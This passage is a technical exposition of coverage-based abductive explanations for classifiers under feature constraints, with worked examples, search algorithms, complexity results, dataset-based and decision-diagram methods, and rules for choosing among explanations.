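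Researchers compared statements relative to background knowledge long before applying the idea to classifiers. *Knowledge Compilation Using Theory Prime Implicates* (Marquis, 1995) uses it to rewrite knowledge bases in a form that makes queries fast to answer. The rewritten knowledge base can be exponentially smaller than one that ignores the background theory.

### Three filters

Cooper and Amgoud define three types of explanation, each stricter than the one before. A set E of literals from a possible input x is a coverage-based explanation (CPI-Xp) of κ(x) when it meets two conditions:

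1. E guarantees the decision over the possible inputs.
2. No other set of literals from x that meets condition 1 strictly subsumes E.

This definition deals with all three of the faults described earlier.

| Fault | AXpcs, with the number of possible inputs each covers | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Superfluous explanation: "not f1" on (0, 0) | {f1 = 0} covers 2, {f2 = 0} covers 1 | {f1 = 0} |
| Redundant explanation: "female or pregnant" on a pregnant woman | {female} covers 2, {pregnant} covers 1 | {female} |
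| Exponential number: "f5" on (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | {f5 = 1} covers 11, six pairs cover 4 each | {f5 = 1} |

In each row, every explanation the filter removes implies the one it keeps, but not the reverse. In the 21-feature version of the last example, the filter reduces 184,757 explanations to one.

Filtering by coverage also works on two harder cases from earlier. For Bob's flu prescription, it keeps {flu, not pregnant} and removes {flu, male}, since no man is pregnant. For the scholarship, it removes {doctoral applicant, has a master's degree} and keeps {doctoral applicant, has a bachelor's degree}. The test of whether the classifier uses each feature had missed the scholarship case.

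The filter drops an explanation only if another explanation's coverage contains its own, not merely because another covers more inputs. In the job-interview example, a student who took Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence has the AXpcs {Knowledge Representation} and {no Logic, Artificial Intelligence}. The first covers four of the nine possible course combinations and the second covers two. The filter keeps both because the second covers the combination of only Probability and Artificial Intelligence, which the first does not cover.

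This filter can leave unnecessary literals in an explanation. For the same student, {no Logic, Probability, Artificial Intelligence} is also a coverage-based explanation. Artificial Intelligence requires Probability, so including Probability does not change the coverage. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define a minimal coverage-based explanation as one with no proper subset that is also a coverage-based explanation. This definition excludes the version with Probability.

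Two minimal explanations can still have the same coverage. Under the original constraints in the master's admission example, the applicant has one coverage-based explanation, {mark of 65, programming, algorithmics}. In their workshop slides, Cooper and Amgoud consider a variant in which everyone who has taken both classes has a computer-science degree. The degree and the pair of classes then imply each other, and five sets of literals cover the same applicants.

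| Filter | What remains in the variant |
|---|---|
| Coverage-based | {degree, mark}, {mark, programming, algorithmics}, {degree, mark, programming}, {degree, mark, algorithmics}, {degree, mark, programming, algorithmics} |
| Minimal | {degree, mark}, {mark, programming, algorithmics} |
| Preferred | either {degree, mark} or {mark, programming, algorithmics} |

Preferred coverage-based explanations include one representative from each group of minimal explanations with equal coverage. The definition doesn't specify which one, so an explainer could always choose the shortest but doesn't have to.

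Every minimal coverage-based explanation is an AXpc. If it contained a literal unnecessary for the guarantee, removing that literal would leave a smaller set that covers all the same possible inputs, and perhaps more. Covering more would violate condition 2, and covering only the same ones would violate minimality. Someone with the complete list of AXpcs can therefore apply the filters using the pairwise test described earlier. For each explanation they delete, a remaining one covers all the same possible inputs.

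Without constraints, the minimal filter returns exactly the ordinary AXps, so it does not shorten lists that are long for reasons other than dependencies. For example, the earlier classifier with ten pairs of independent features has 1,024 AXps for a single decision, and the filter keeps them all.

### A worked example

The majority-vote example shows what the filter does when an explanation contains a fact that counts against the decision. The setting comes from Yu and colleagues, who used it to show that an AXpc need not be part of any AXp. The classifier has three yes/no features, a, b and c, and outputs 1 when at least two of them equal 1. In the committee version, c is Carol's vote. The constraints are "c = 0 implies a = 1" and "c = 0 implies b = 1", and the input to explain is (1, 1, 0).

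| Input (a, b, c) | Possible? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | no | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | yes | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | no | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | yes | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | no | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | yes | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | yes | 1 |

Over all eight inputs, the only AXp is {a = 1, b = 1}. Neither literal is sufficient alone, because the classifier outputs 0 on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Adding c = 0 to either literal doesn't make it sufficient, since both of these inputs have c = 0.

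The constraints exclude both counterexamples. Of the five possible inputs, only (0, 0, 1) receives output 0, and it differs from (1, 1, 0) in every feature. Any single literal from (1, 1, 0) therefore excludes (0, 0, 1), so the AXpcs are {a = 1}, {b = 1} and {c = 0}.

a = 1 alone guarantees a majority of 1s. If c = 1, then a and c are both 1. If c = 0, the second constraint forces b = 1, so a and b are both 1. The same reasoning works for b = 1.

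All seven non-empty sets of literals from the input are sufficient over the possible inputs. The table gives their coverage.

| Literals | Possible inputs covered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| {a = 1} | (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| {b = 1} | (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| {a = 1, b = 1} | (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| {c = 0} | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| any other set containing c = 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

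{a = 1} and {b = 1} both strictly subsume {c = 0}, so the filter removes {c = 0}. Neither subsumes the other, because only {a = 1} covers (1, 0, 1) and only {b = 1} covers (0, 1, 1). Both are coverage-based explanations. They are also minimal and differ in coverage, so the stricter filters keep them too. Together they cover all four possible inputs with output 1.

The filter also excludes {a = 1, b = 1}, the only explanation that needs no constraints. The explanation {a = 1} depends on the rule that c = 0 implies b = 1. If that rule is false, one yes vote does not guarantee a majority, and {a = 1, b = 1} should be used instead.

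### Searching for a coverage-based explanation

Comparing all the sufficient explanations is easy when there are seven of them, but not when there are thousands. In the appendix to the full version of their paper, Cooper and Amgoud give an algorithm that finds one coverage-based explanation without listing the others:

1. Start with E equal to the whole instance.
2. Collect L, the set of all literals in the instance that E implies under the constraints. L includes E itself.
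3. Search the subsets of L for a sufficient explanation that does not imply E.
4. If there is one, replace E with it and return to step 2. Otherwise, return E.

Step 3 can ignore literals outside L, because E implies every literal in any explanation that subsumes it. E also implies every subset of L. If one of these subsets is sufficient but does not imply E, it covers everything that E covers and at least one more possible input, so it strictly subsumes E.

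The search in step 3 starts with L and deletes one literal at a time. For each candidate, the solver first looks for a possible input that has all the candidate's literals but receives a different decision. If one exists, the algorithm discards the candidate and all its subsets, since that input also has every subset's literals. Otherwise, the solver looks for a possible input that has all the candidate's literals but lacks some literal in E. If it finds one, the candidate strictly subsumes E and the search ends. If it doesn't, the candidate has the same coverage as E, and the algorithm deletes another literal.

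When no set without a particular literal works, the algorithm puts that literal back and keeps it while trying to delete the others, so it doesn't examine the same part of the search twice.

The table shows the whole run for the majority-vote example, with deletions in the order a, b, c.

| Step | Current E | Candidate | Sufficient? | Implies E? | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a = 1, b = 1, c = 0} | {a = 1, b = 1, c = 0} | yes | yes | delete a = 1 |
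| 2 | same | {b = 1, c = 0} | yes | yes | delete b = 1 |
| 3 | same | {c = 0} | yes | yes | delete c = 0 |
| 4 | same | { } | no | not tested | go back to {b = 1, c = 0} and delete c = 0 |
| 5 | same | {b = 1} | yes | no | replace E with {b = 1} |
| 6 | {b = 1} | {b = 1} | yes | yes | delete b = 1 |
| 7 | {b = 1} | { } | no | not tested | return {b = 1} |

In steps 1 to 3, every candidate contains c = 0, which forces the other two values, so each covers only (1, 1, 0), the same as E. The empty set in step 4 applies to every input, including (0, 0, 1), so it guarantees nothing. The algorithm then returns to {b = 1, c = 0}. It has already tried deleting b = 1 from this set, so it keeps b = 1 and deletes c = 0. The result, {b = 1}, also covers (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so it is a better explanation by the coverage criterion.

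In the second round, b = 1 implies neither a = 1 nor c = 0, because (0, 1, 1) is possible. L therefore contains only b = 1, and its only proper subset is the empty set. The algorithm stops and returns {b = 1}.

The ordinary deletion procedure, run over the possible inputs in the same order, returns {c = 0}. It deletes a = 1 because {b = 1, c = 0} is sufficient, then deletes b = 1 because {c = 0} is sufficient. It never restores a literal, so it cannot recover a = 1 and b = 1, which would have given wider coverage.

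The order of deletion still affects the new algorithm's result. If it tries to delete b before a, it returns {a = 1}. No order makes it return {c = 0}.

The algorithm can also start from another tool's explanation. Suppose a deletion procedure returns {c = 0}. This literal implies the other two, so L is again the whole instance, and the search reaches {b = 1} in the same way. For the classifier "not f1", the algorithm similarly replaces {f2 = 0} with {f1 = 0}. The pairwise test cannot do this when the list contains only one explanation.

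Each round makes L smaller. The new explanation is a subset of L, so the old explanation implies it and everything it implies, and so L cannot grow. If L stayed the same, the new explanation would imply the old one, and the algorithm would not have chosen it. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of features, but a single round can be slow because the number of candidates can grow exponentially.

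Without constraints, the algorithm works the same way as the ordinary deletion procedure. A smaller sufficient set always covers inputs that the larger set does not, so the algorithm accepts it immediately and never backtracks.

The algorithm can return an explanation with unnecessary literals. Suppose two features A and B always have the same value, and the classifier outputs A. For the input (1, 1), the explanations {A = 1}, {B = 1} and {A = 1, B = 1} all cover only that input. None covers strictly more than another, so the algorithm returns the whole instance, {A = 1, B = 1}.

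Another deletion pass turns this result into a minimal explanation. It goes through the literals and drops each one if the rest are still sufficient. Cooper and Amgoud's version also checks that the coverage stays the same, but this is unnecessary. A sufficient subset covers at least as much, and it can't cover more, because no other explanation strictly subsumes a coverage-based one.

In the example, the pass returns {B = 1} if it tests A first, although the classifier uses only A. The explanations based on A and B have equal coverage, so coverage cannot show which one reflects how the classifier works.

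A single minimal explanation also counts as a preferred one because it has no other explanation to duplicate, so the two types differ only when someone wants the full list. Cooper and Amgoud leave open how to generate all the preferred explanations directly.

### Seven properties of a good explainer

Cooper and Amgoud also compare explanation types by which of seven properties each one guarantees. The first four in the table have counterparts in earlier work by Amgoud and Ben-Naim on explaining a classifier's overall behaviour. The other three are new and concern constraints. The last column lists the types that can violate each property when we judge them over the possible inputs.

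| Property | Requirement | Types that can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every possible input has at least one explanation. | none |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. | none |
| Irreducibility | Removing any literal from an explanation lets in a possible input with a different decision. | AXps, coverage-based |
| Coherence | Explanations of two different decisions never apply to the same possible input. | none |
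| Consistency | Every explanation satisfies the constraints. | none |
| Independence | No explanation of a decision implies another that does not imply it in return. | AXps, AXpcs |
| Non-equivalence | No two explanations of a decision have the same coverage. | AXps, AXpcs, coverage-based, minimal |

Only preferred coverage-based explanations satisfy all seven. The coverage criterion provides independence, minimality provides irreducibility, and choosing one representative per group provides non-equivalence.

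The four properties that no type violates are easier to guarantee. Success holds because the whole instance is always sufficient, and because an input has finitely many sets of literals, so repeatedly replacing an explanation with one that strictly subsumes it must eventually stop. Consistency holds because every explanation is part of a possible input.

Non-triviality requires that at least two decisions occur among the possible inputs. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 only for pregnant men outputs 0 for every possible person. The empty set then guarantees its decision, so an explanation need not mention any fact about the person.

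Violations of coherence reveal false explanations. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a mouse counts as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle counts as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so at least one of the explanations must be wrong. Explanations that hold over all possible inputs cannot conflict like this, because the classifier would have to give the same input two different decisions.

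Explanations checked only against a dataset can conflict, since the dataset may omit unusual cases such as a platypus. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) proves that an explainer of this kind cannot guarantee both coherence and irreducibility if it must always return an explanation made of the input's own literals.

### Ordinary explanations in the published comparison

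The table above differs from the published one in two places. Cooper and Amgoud list AXps as irreducible and non-equivalent, but neither claim holds when only possible inputs are considered.

The appendix proves irreducibility for AXpcs and says the proof for other minimal types is similar. But for AXps, the counterexample that makes a literal necessary may be an impossible input. In the majority-vote example, b = 1 is necessary in the AXp {a = 1, b = 1} only because of (1, 0, 0), which the constraints exclude.

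The proof of non-equivalence uses the fact that two different sets of literals never have the same coverage over all inputs, but the paper defines equivalence over only the possible inputs.

Cooper and Amgoud recognize that AXps satisfy non-equivalence only because AXps "consider the entire feature space", and they call the result surprising. But in the table, they judge independence over the possible inputs instead.

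| Property of AXps | Judged over all inputs | Judged over the possible inputs | Published entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Independence | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Non-equivalence | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

Over all inputs, including impossible ones, one AXp can imply another only by containing it, and no AXp contains another because AXps are minimal. AXps therefore satisfy all three properties if we count impossible inputs, but can violate all of them otherwise. The published column matches neither result.

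The published table could mislead someone choosing between types of explanation. It lists AXps, unlike AXpcs, as never repeating the same content in different words, but the earlier admission example shows that AXps can do so too. Correcting the table doesn't affect the paper's main result, since the preferred type satisfies every property over the possible inputs.

The names can also cause confusion because the 2022 slides use "AXp" for an explanation computed under constraints, which the later paper calls an AXpc. The slides contain an earlier comparison with fewer properties.

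A more serious limitation is that independence and non-equivalence apply to lists, not to individual explanations. An explainer that runs the deletion procedure over the possible inputs and returns one AXpc for each decision satisfies both properties automatically, because its list never has a second entry. It satisfies the other five properties because AXpcs do. Yet it can return {c = 0} for the majority vote and {f2 = 0} for "not f1".

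An explainer can therefore have all seven properties and still give superfluous explanations. The definition of a coverage-based explanation avoids this by comparing each explanation with every other sufficient one, including those the explainer would not list. For software that shows people only one explanation, requiring this comparison is better than requiring the seven properties.

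## What the filter costs and how to make it cheaper

Comparing an explanation with every other sufficient one can take far longer than finding an ordinary explanation, because an input with 30 features has about a billion sets of literals. Checking only the inputs in a dataset is faster but can produce false explanations. Storing all the explanations in a compact graph also saves time but works only for some models.

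### Why the check is expensive

Checking that a set of literals guarantees a decision means searching for a counterexample. A counterexample may take a long search to find but is easy to verify. Problems in which every "no" answer has a short, easily verified proof form the class co-NP. This check is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class.

The coverage check asks for more. As in the search algorithm, let L be the set of the input's literals that E implies under the constraints. A sufficient explanation E is coverage-based exactly when

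∀E′ ⊆ L: (∃y: C(y) ∧ E′(y) ∧ κ(y) ≠ κ(x)) ∨ (∀z: C(z) ∧ E′(z) → E(z))

Each rival E′ must either fail on some possible input y or cover nothing that E doesn't. The extra quantifier appears because each rival may need its own counterexample. Even a correct guess at a better explanation is hard to confirm, because someone still has to check that it guarantees the decision.

Cooper and Amgoud prove that this check is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Π₂ᵖ is the class of "for all, there exists" questions, one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

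The proof turns any question of the form "for every w, is there a z that makes the formula φ(w, z) true?" into a coverage check. The classifier outputs 1 if a feature s equals 1 or if φ is false. Every feature of the input equals 1, and the explanation to check is {s = 1}. Each yes/no variable in w becomes a pair of features, which the constraints set both to 1 when s = 1 and to opposite values when s = 0.

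A rival explanation sets one feature from each pair to 1, which fixes a value for every variable in w. It covers every input with s = 1 and some with s = 0, so if it is sufficient, {s = 1} is not a coverage-based explanation. It is insufficient exactly when some z makes φ true for that w. Therefore {s = 1} is a coverage-based explanation exactly when every w has such a z.

| Task, for n features | Cost in the worst case |
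|---|---|
| Check that a set guarantees the decision | one solver call (co-NP-complete) |
| Find one AXp or AXpc | n solver calls |
| Check that an explanation is coverage-based | Π₂ᵖ-complete, with up to exponentially many solver calls |
| Find one coverage-based explanation | at most n coverage checks |
| Make it minimal | n more solver calls |

Cooper and Amgoud count 2n calls in the last row because their version includes the unnecessary coverage test mentioned earlier. Finding one preferred explanation takes as many calls as finding one minimal explanation.

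The amount of computation depends heavily on the size of L. If the search starts from the AXpc {pregnant}, L contains only "pregnant" and "female", so there are four subsets to consider. One-hot encodings make L much larger. In a category with 14 columns, a 1 in one column implies a 0 in the other 13, so a single literal produces 16,384 subsets. Storing the category as one feature with 14 values avoids this.

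The coverage check is also easier when the guarantee is easy to verify. If a decision tree's constraints are all two-literal clauses, a fast algorithm can test whether any given rival explanation meets the guarantee. Only the outer "for all" then remains difficult, so the coverage check is in co-NP and a single solver call can search for a better explanation.

### Checking only a dataset

Let T be a dataset of possible inputs, together with the classifier's decision on each. A set E of literals from the input x is sufficient on the data when

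∀y ∈ T: E(y) → κ(y) = κ(x)

A dataset-based AXp is a minimal set that meets this condition. A dataset-based coverage-based explanation also meets it, and no other set that meets it covers all the same records and at least one more. The records can come from the training data or from running the classifier on generated inputs. Neither option requires knowing how the classifier works inside.

The table gives Cooper and Amgoud's running times for m records and n features, with the rough number of steps for 10,000 records and 20 features.

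| Task | Order of running time | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient on the data | mn | 200,000 |
| Find one AXp | mn² | 4 million |
| Check that an explanation is coverage-based | m²n | 2 billion |
| Find one coverage-based explanation | m²n² | 40 billion |

The filter multiplies the computation needed to find an explanation by the number of records, but it no longer has to check exponentially many rivals. Suppose some rival beats E and covers a record y that E does not cover. All the rival's literals then belong to both L and y. The set of all literals that L and y share contains the rival, so it is also sufficient, and it covers y and everything that E covers. The software therefore needs to test only this set for each record, or at most m sets.

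### A false explanation that passes

An explanation that holds for every record in a dataset can still fail on other inputs. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with four yes/no features, the classifier (f1 ∧ f2) ∨ (f3 ∧ f4), and a dataset of six records.

| Record (f1, f2, f3, f4) | Decision |
|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
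| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The AXps for (1, 1, 1, 1) are {f1 = 1, f2 = 1} and {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} over all inputs, but {f1 = 1} and {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} on the data. {f1 = 1} is false because the classifier outputs 0 on (1, 0, 0, 0). It holds on the data only because every record with f1 = 1 also has f2 = 1.

The coverage filter does not remove {f1 = 1}. That explanation covers the last two records, while {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} covers the fourth and fifth, so neither subsumes the other. The minimal filter keeps {f1 = 1}, which is false, and removes the true explanation {f1 = 1, f2 = 1}, because both cover the same records and {f1 = 1} is shorter.

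Removing the record (0, 0, 1, 1) from the data makes the result worse. Then {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} covers only (1, 1, 1, 1), and {f1 = 1} strictly subsumes it. The minimal filter returns only one explanation, which is false.

Adding the counterexample (1, 0, 0, 0) to the original six records eliminates {f1 = 1}, but the dataset-based AXps are then {f1 = 1, f2 = 1}, {f1 = 1, f3 = 1}, {f1 = 1, f4 = 1} and {f3 = 1, f4 = 1}. The second and third are false. The coverage filter removes {f1 = 1, f3 = 1} but keeps {f1 = 1, f4 = 1}, which covers the same records as {f1 = 1, f2 = 1}.

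In other cases, the filter removes a false explanation. Consider the classifier "not f1" with no constraints and the records (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The dataset-based AXps for (0, 1) are {f1 = 0} and {f2 = 1}. The second is false because the classifier outputs 0 on (1, 1). The filter removes it because {f1 = 0} covers one more record. Wide coverage in a dataset is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

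Cooper and Amgoud note that a dataset-based AXp is equivalent to an AXp under an artificial constraint that only the recorded inputs can occur. In the six-row example, this constraint has the same effect as mining the false rule "if f1 = 1, then f2 = 1". A reviewer can read and reject a mined rule, but the assumption behind a dataset-based AXp is not written down.

Missing records can also hide which of two explanations is more general. Suppose f1 = 1 implies f2 = 1, the classifier outputs 1 when either feature equals 1, and the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Then {f1 = 1} and {f2 = 1} both cover only (1, 1), so the coverage filter keeps both. Over all possible inputs, {f2 = 1} also covers (0, 1), so it strictly subsumes {f1 = 1}. The preferred filter would keep only one of the two, possibly the narrower one.

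Users can often test an explanation after finding it. If a solver can handle the model, one call determines whether the explanation holds for all possible inputs. If users can only run the model, they can fix the explanation's literals and choose the other values at random. For {f1 = 1} in the six-row example, three of the eight matching inputs are counterexamples, so ten random trials have a 99% chance of finding one. Rare counterexamples would take many more trials to find, and the generated inputs must satisfy the constraints.

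### Explanations that contradict each other

False explanations can also conflict, which violates coherence. In the earlier platypus example, the explanations for the mouse and the eagle pass if the dataset contains no animal that both produces milk and lays eggs.

Cooper and Amgoud show that coverage filtering does not restore coherence. In their example, a dataset of four second-hand cars supports "high power" as an explanation for "expensive" and "red" as an explanation for "not expensive". Both explanations pass the filter, but they conflict if a powerful red car is possible.

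*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* examines whether a better design could avoid such conflicts. It identifies which combinations of ten properties no dataset-based explainer can satisfy. For example, an explainer cannot be both coherent and irreducible if it must always return an explanation made of the input's own literals, as an example with four records shows.

| Record (f1, f2, f3) | Decision | Irreducible explanations |
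|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | {f1 = 1} |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | not needed here |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | {f2 = 1} |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | not needed here |

The first record differs from the second only in f1, so any explanation of its decision must include f1 = 1. No other record has f1 = 1, so that literal is enough. For the same reason, {f2 = 1} is the only irreducible explanation for the third record. Both explanations apply to (1, 1, 0), so they conflict, and the explainer has no other irreducible explanations to choose from.

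Coherence also conflicts with completeness, which requires an explainer to return every set of literals that is sufficient on the data. A coherent explainer therefore has to leave out some of these sets.

The paper proposes two kinds of coherent explainer that can find an explanation in polynomial time. The first returns only "irrefutable" explanations, which do not conflict with any explanation that the data support for another class. The second trains a simpler classifier, such as a decision tree, that agrees with the original on every record, then explains the simpler classifier over all inputs.

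Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui tried both ordinary dataset-based explanations and irrefutable ones on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. The ordinary ones include {milk} for classifying an antelope as a mammal and {feathers} for classifying a crow as a bird. These conflict because the paper allows every combination of features, including milk with feathers. An irrefutable explanation for the antelope has 14 literals, including that it has a tail and is not venomous.

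No animal in the dataset has both milk and feathers. If a constraint excluded this combination, {milk} and {feathers} would no longer conflict. Some of the 14 literals may therefore be there only to prevent conflicts over animals that don't exist.

The decision tree trained on the same data first tests whether an animal produces milk, so {milk} is sufficient for the antelope. Every explanation for the crow must include "no milk", which prevents a conflict. But these explanations describe the tree and may be false for the original classifier on new animals. The choice of tree is also largely arbitrary, since another tree could fit the 101 animals equally well and give different explanations.

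### Faster algorithms for datasets

Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, reduce the time for finding one dataset-based AXp from order mn² to order mn, where m is the number of features and n is the number of records. The method first lists how the input differs from each record that received another decision. In the six-row example, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) differs from three such records.

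| Record with decision 0 | Features that differ |
|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | f1, f3, f4 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | f1, f3 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | f1, f4 |

Changing the listed features turns the input into that record and flips the decision. The minimal sets, {f1, f3} and {f1, f4}, are therefore the contrastive explanations (CXps) on this dataset. By the duality described earlier, an AXp is a minimal set containing at least one feature from each CXp, so the AXps are {f1} and {f3, f4}.

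To find one AXp, the algorithm starts with all the features and counts how many of them distinguish the input from each of the three records. The counts are 3, 2 and 2. Dropping f1 reduces them to 2, 1 and 1, and dropping f2 changes nothing. Dropping f3 would reduce the second count to 0, leaving nothing to distinguish the input from that record, so the algorithm keeps f3. It keeps f4 because dropping it would reduce the third count to 0. The result is {f3 = 1, f4 = 1}, an explanation that is true for all inputs. If the algorithm tries f1 last, it returns the false explanation {f1 = 1}.

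Contrastive explanations are more reliable than abductive ones in this setting, because a new record can show that an abductive explanation is false. Each contrastive explanation leads to an actual record, so the change certainly flips the decision, and it respects the constraints if the records are real. More data can show that a smaller change is enough, but not that the original change fails.

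A dataset has at most one CXp per record, but the number of AXps can grow exponentially. Finding a shortest AXp is NP-hard even on a dataset. Marques-Silva and colleagues measured running times on 30 datasets and averaged them over ten inputs per dataset. The datasets had 1,000 to more than a million records and 10 to 250 features.

| Task | Longest average time on any dataset |
|---|---|
| One CXp | 16.3 seconds |
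| All CXps | 31,176 seconds (8.7 hours) |
| One AXp, given all CXps | 71.3 seconds |
| One shortest AXp, given all CXps | 66.8 seconds |
| 10,000 AXps, given all CXps | 139.2 seconds |

Finding all the CXps took more than 250 seconds on only seven datasets. The last three rows exclude this step, although the algorithm for a single AXp can also work without it.

The experiments compared feature values by exact equality, even for real-valued features, which can make a sufficient explanation uninformative. If only one person in the data has an income of exactly $45,127, that income alone is a sufficient explanation, because it covers nobody else. A coverage filter would remove this explanation if a broader one existed, but the paper does not include such a filter.

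### Filtering inside a decision diagram

The second remedy, from *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* (Liem and Dubslaff, 2026), preserves the guarantee over all possible inputs. It stores all the explanations of an outcome in a binary decision diagram and filters them without listing them. Such a diagram tests yes/no features in a fixed order and merges identical parts, so a small graph can represent a very large set of explanations.

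A feature can be absent from an explanation, present with value 0, or present with value 1. The diagram records this with two extra yes/no variables per feature, one for whether it occurs and one for its value.

A method that Coudert and Madre published in 1992 builds the diagram one feature at a time. For a feature f, it first finds the minimal explanations that omit f and work for both of its values. It then fixes f at 1, finds the minimal explanations again, discards any it already has, and adds f = 1 to the rest. It does the same for f = 0.

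To account for constraints, Liem and Dubslaff apply this method to the function "constraints imply decision" described earlier. They then offer three filters, each of which compares every explanation with a fixed set of inputs. The table shows them applied to the majority-vote example, whose explanations are {a = 1}, {b = 1} and {c = 0}.

| Filter | Keeps explanations that cover | Set of inputs in this example | Explanations kept |
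|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | at least one input in the set | possible inputs with output 1 | all three |
| Universal | every input in the set | possible inputs with output 1 | none |
| Subset | only inputs in the set | all possible inputs | none |

The existential filter removes explanations that apply only to impossible inputs, such as {male, pregnant}. The universal filter removes all three explanations here because none covers all four possible inputs with output 1. The subset filter removes them because each also covers an impossible input. The paper's introduction describes the universal filter as keeping explanations that cover only valid inputs, but the filter's formal definition matches the table.

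All three filters can therefore compare explanations with constraints, but none compares explanations with each other. A separate procedure for finding the "most general causes" does this with the universal filter, replacing the fixed set with the possible inputs that another explanation covers.

In the majority-vote example, suppose the procedure starts with {c = 0}, which covers only (1, 1, 0). The universal filter finds that {a = 1} and {b = 1} also cover this input. The procedure moves to {a = 1}, which covers three possible inputs, and finds no other explanation that covers them all, so it keeps {a = 1} and later {b = 1} for the same reason. It discards {c = 0}, as the coverage filter did.

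Both methods use the same criterion, but the diagram can be reused for everyone who received the same decision. Any explanation that subsumes one of a person's explanations also applies to that person, so once the procedure has found the most general explanations of an outcome, the software only needs to select those that match each person's input.

Liem and Dubslaff demonstrate their tools on a configurable email system. One of its properties has three minimal explanations: {RSA}, {AES} and {encryption, no Caesar cipher}. The third covers every valid configuration that the other two cover, so only the third remains after generalisation.

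The paper reports no benchmark results and leaves a comparison with the older approach to future work. It states that each filter takes time at most quadratic in the size of the smaller diagram, but this bound seems too low. For example, a constraint on only the last feature has a tiny diagram, but the filter may still have to go through the whole diagram of explanations.

The generalisation procedure also processes explanations one coverage at a time. For the earlier classifier with ten pairs of independent features, it would need 1,024 rounds, even if a small diagram could store all the explanations.

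### Which method to use

| Situation | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of up to a few hundred AXpcs | Compare them in pairs | The list must be complete |
| A model that a solver can handle, with one explanation needed per decision | Find an AXpc, then search for one that strictly subsumes it | One-hot columns can make the search very long |
| A small model with yes/no features and many decisions to explain | Decision diagram with generalisation | The diagram may be too large, and no timings exist |
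| A black box or large neural network, with up to about 10,000 records | Dataset-based coverage filter | Explanations can be false or conflict |
| A black box or large neural network, with up to about a million records | Dataset-based AXps and CXps, without the filter | AXps can be false, and the list can contain redundant ones |

The record counts are rough guides that assume about 20 features. With a million records, the filter takes about 400 trillion steps in the worst case, or more than four days at a billion steps per second.

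## Other rules for choosing among explanations

The coverage filter compares explanations by what they imply, which can take a long time. Many explainers use a simpler rule instead, such as returning the shortest explanation, the one a user would prefer, or the one that applies to the most inputs. Most of these rules ignore dependencies between features, so whether they remove a superfluous or redundant explanation is partly luck.

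### The fewest literals

An explainer can keep only the explanations with the fewest literals. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which holds for every explanation on the list. The rule works well in the five-feature example, where it keeps {f5 = 1}, which has one literal, and drops the six superfluous pairs. But {female} and {pregnant} tie, as do {f1 = 0} and {f2 = 0}. In the master's admission example, the rule keeps the redundant explanation {computer-science degree, mark of 65} and drops the more general {mark of 65, programming, algorithmics}, which has one more literal.

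In their paper on association rules, Audemard and colleagues describe the smallest explanations as among the most general. This is true for independent yes/no conditions, but it can fail under the threshold rules that the paper uses. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $30,000, and an applicant earns $45,000. The explanations {income ≥ $40,000} and {income ≥ $30,000} each have one literal, but the second covers more people.

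Finding a shortest explanation is hard even for a decision tree, so Audemard and colleagues approximate one by running a deletion procedure in 100 random orders and keeping the shortest result. Each run took less than a second on average, even with 100,000 mined rules, partly because the procedure uses only a simple form of inference, which applies a rule once all its conditions are known to hold. For example, it doesn't conclude b from "a or b" and "not a or b". Missing such a conclusion can leave unnecessary literals in an explanation but can't make the explanation false.

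A decision can also have many shortest explanations. In the earlier example with ten pairs of independent features, all 1,024 AXps have ten literals.

### Stated preferences

Users can break ties between explanations by saying which features they want to see. *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) describes four ways to do this.

| What the user states | Which explanations the software returns | Cost for a random forest |
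|---|---|---|
| A set of allowed features | Those that use no other feature | polynomial |
| A formula | Those that imply the formula | polynomial for common types of formula |
| A ranking of features in tiers | Those that avoid the least wanted tier as far as possible, then the next | polynomial |
| A weight for each feature | Those with the lowest total weight | NP-hard |

In *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues proposed majoritary reasons as explanations for random forests. A majoritary reason is a set of literals that guarantees the decision in more than half of the trees, and no literal can be dropped from it without losing that majority. It therefore also guarantees the forest's decision, but it may contain literals that aren't needed to guarantee that decision, because different trees can form the majority on different inputs.

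The 2022 experiments used weights and gave the solver 60 seconds per input. The table shows the average number of lowest-weight explanations, counting only inputs for which the solver found all of them.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights from SHAP scores | Weights from word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| divorce | 41.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| compas | 6.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| placement | 50.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
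| banknote | 11.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

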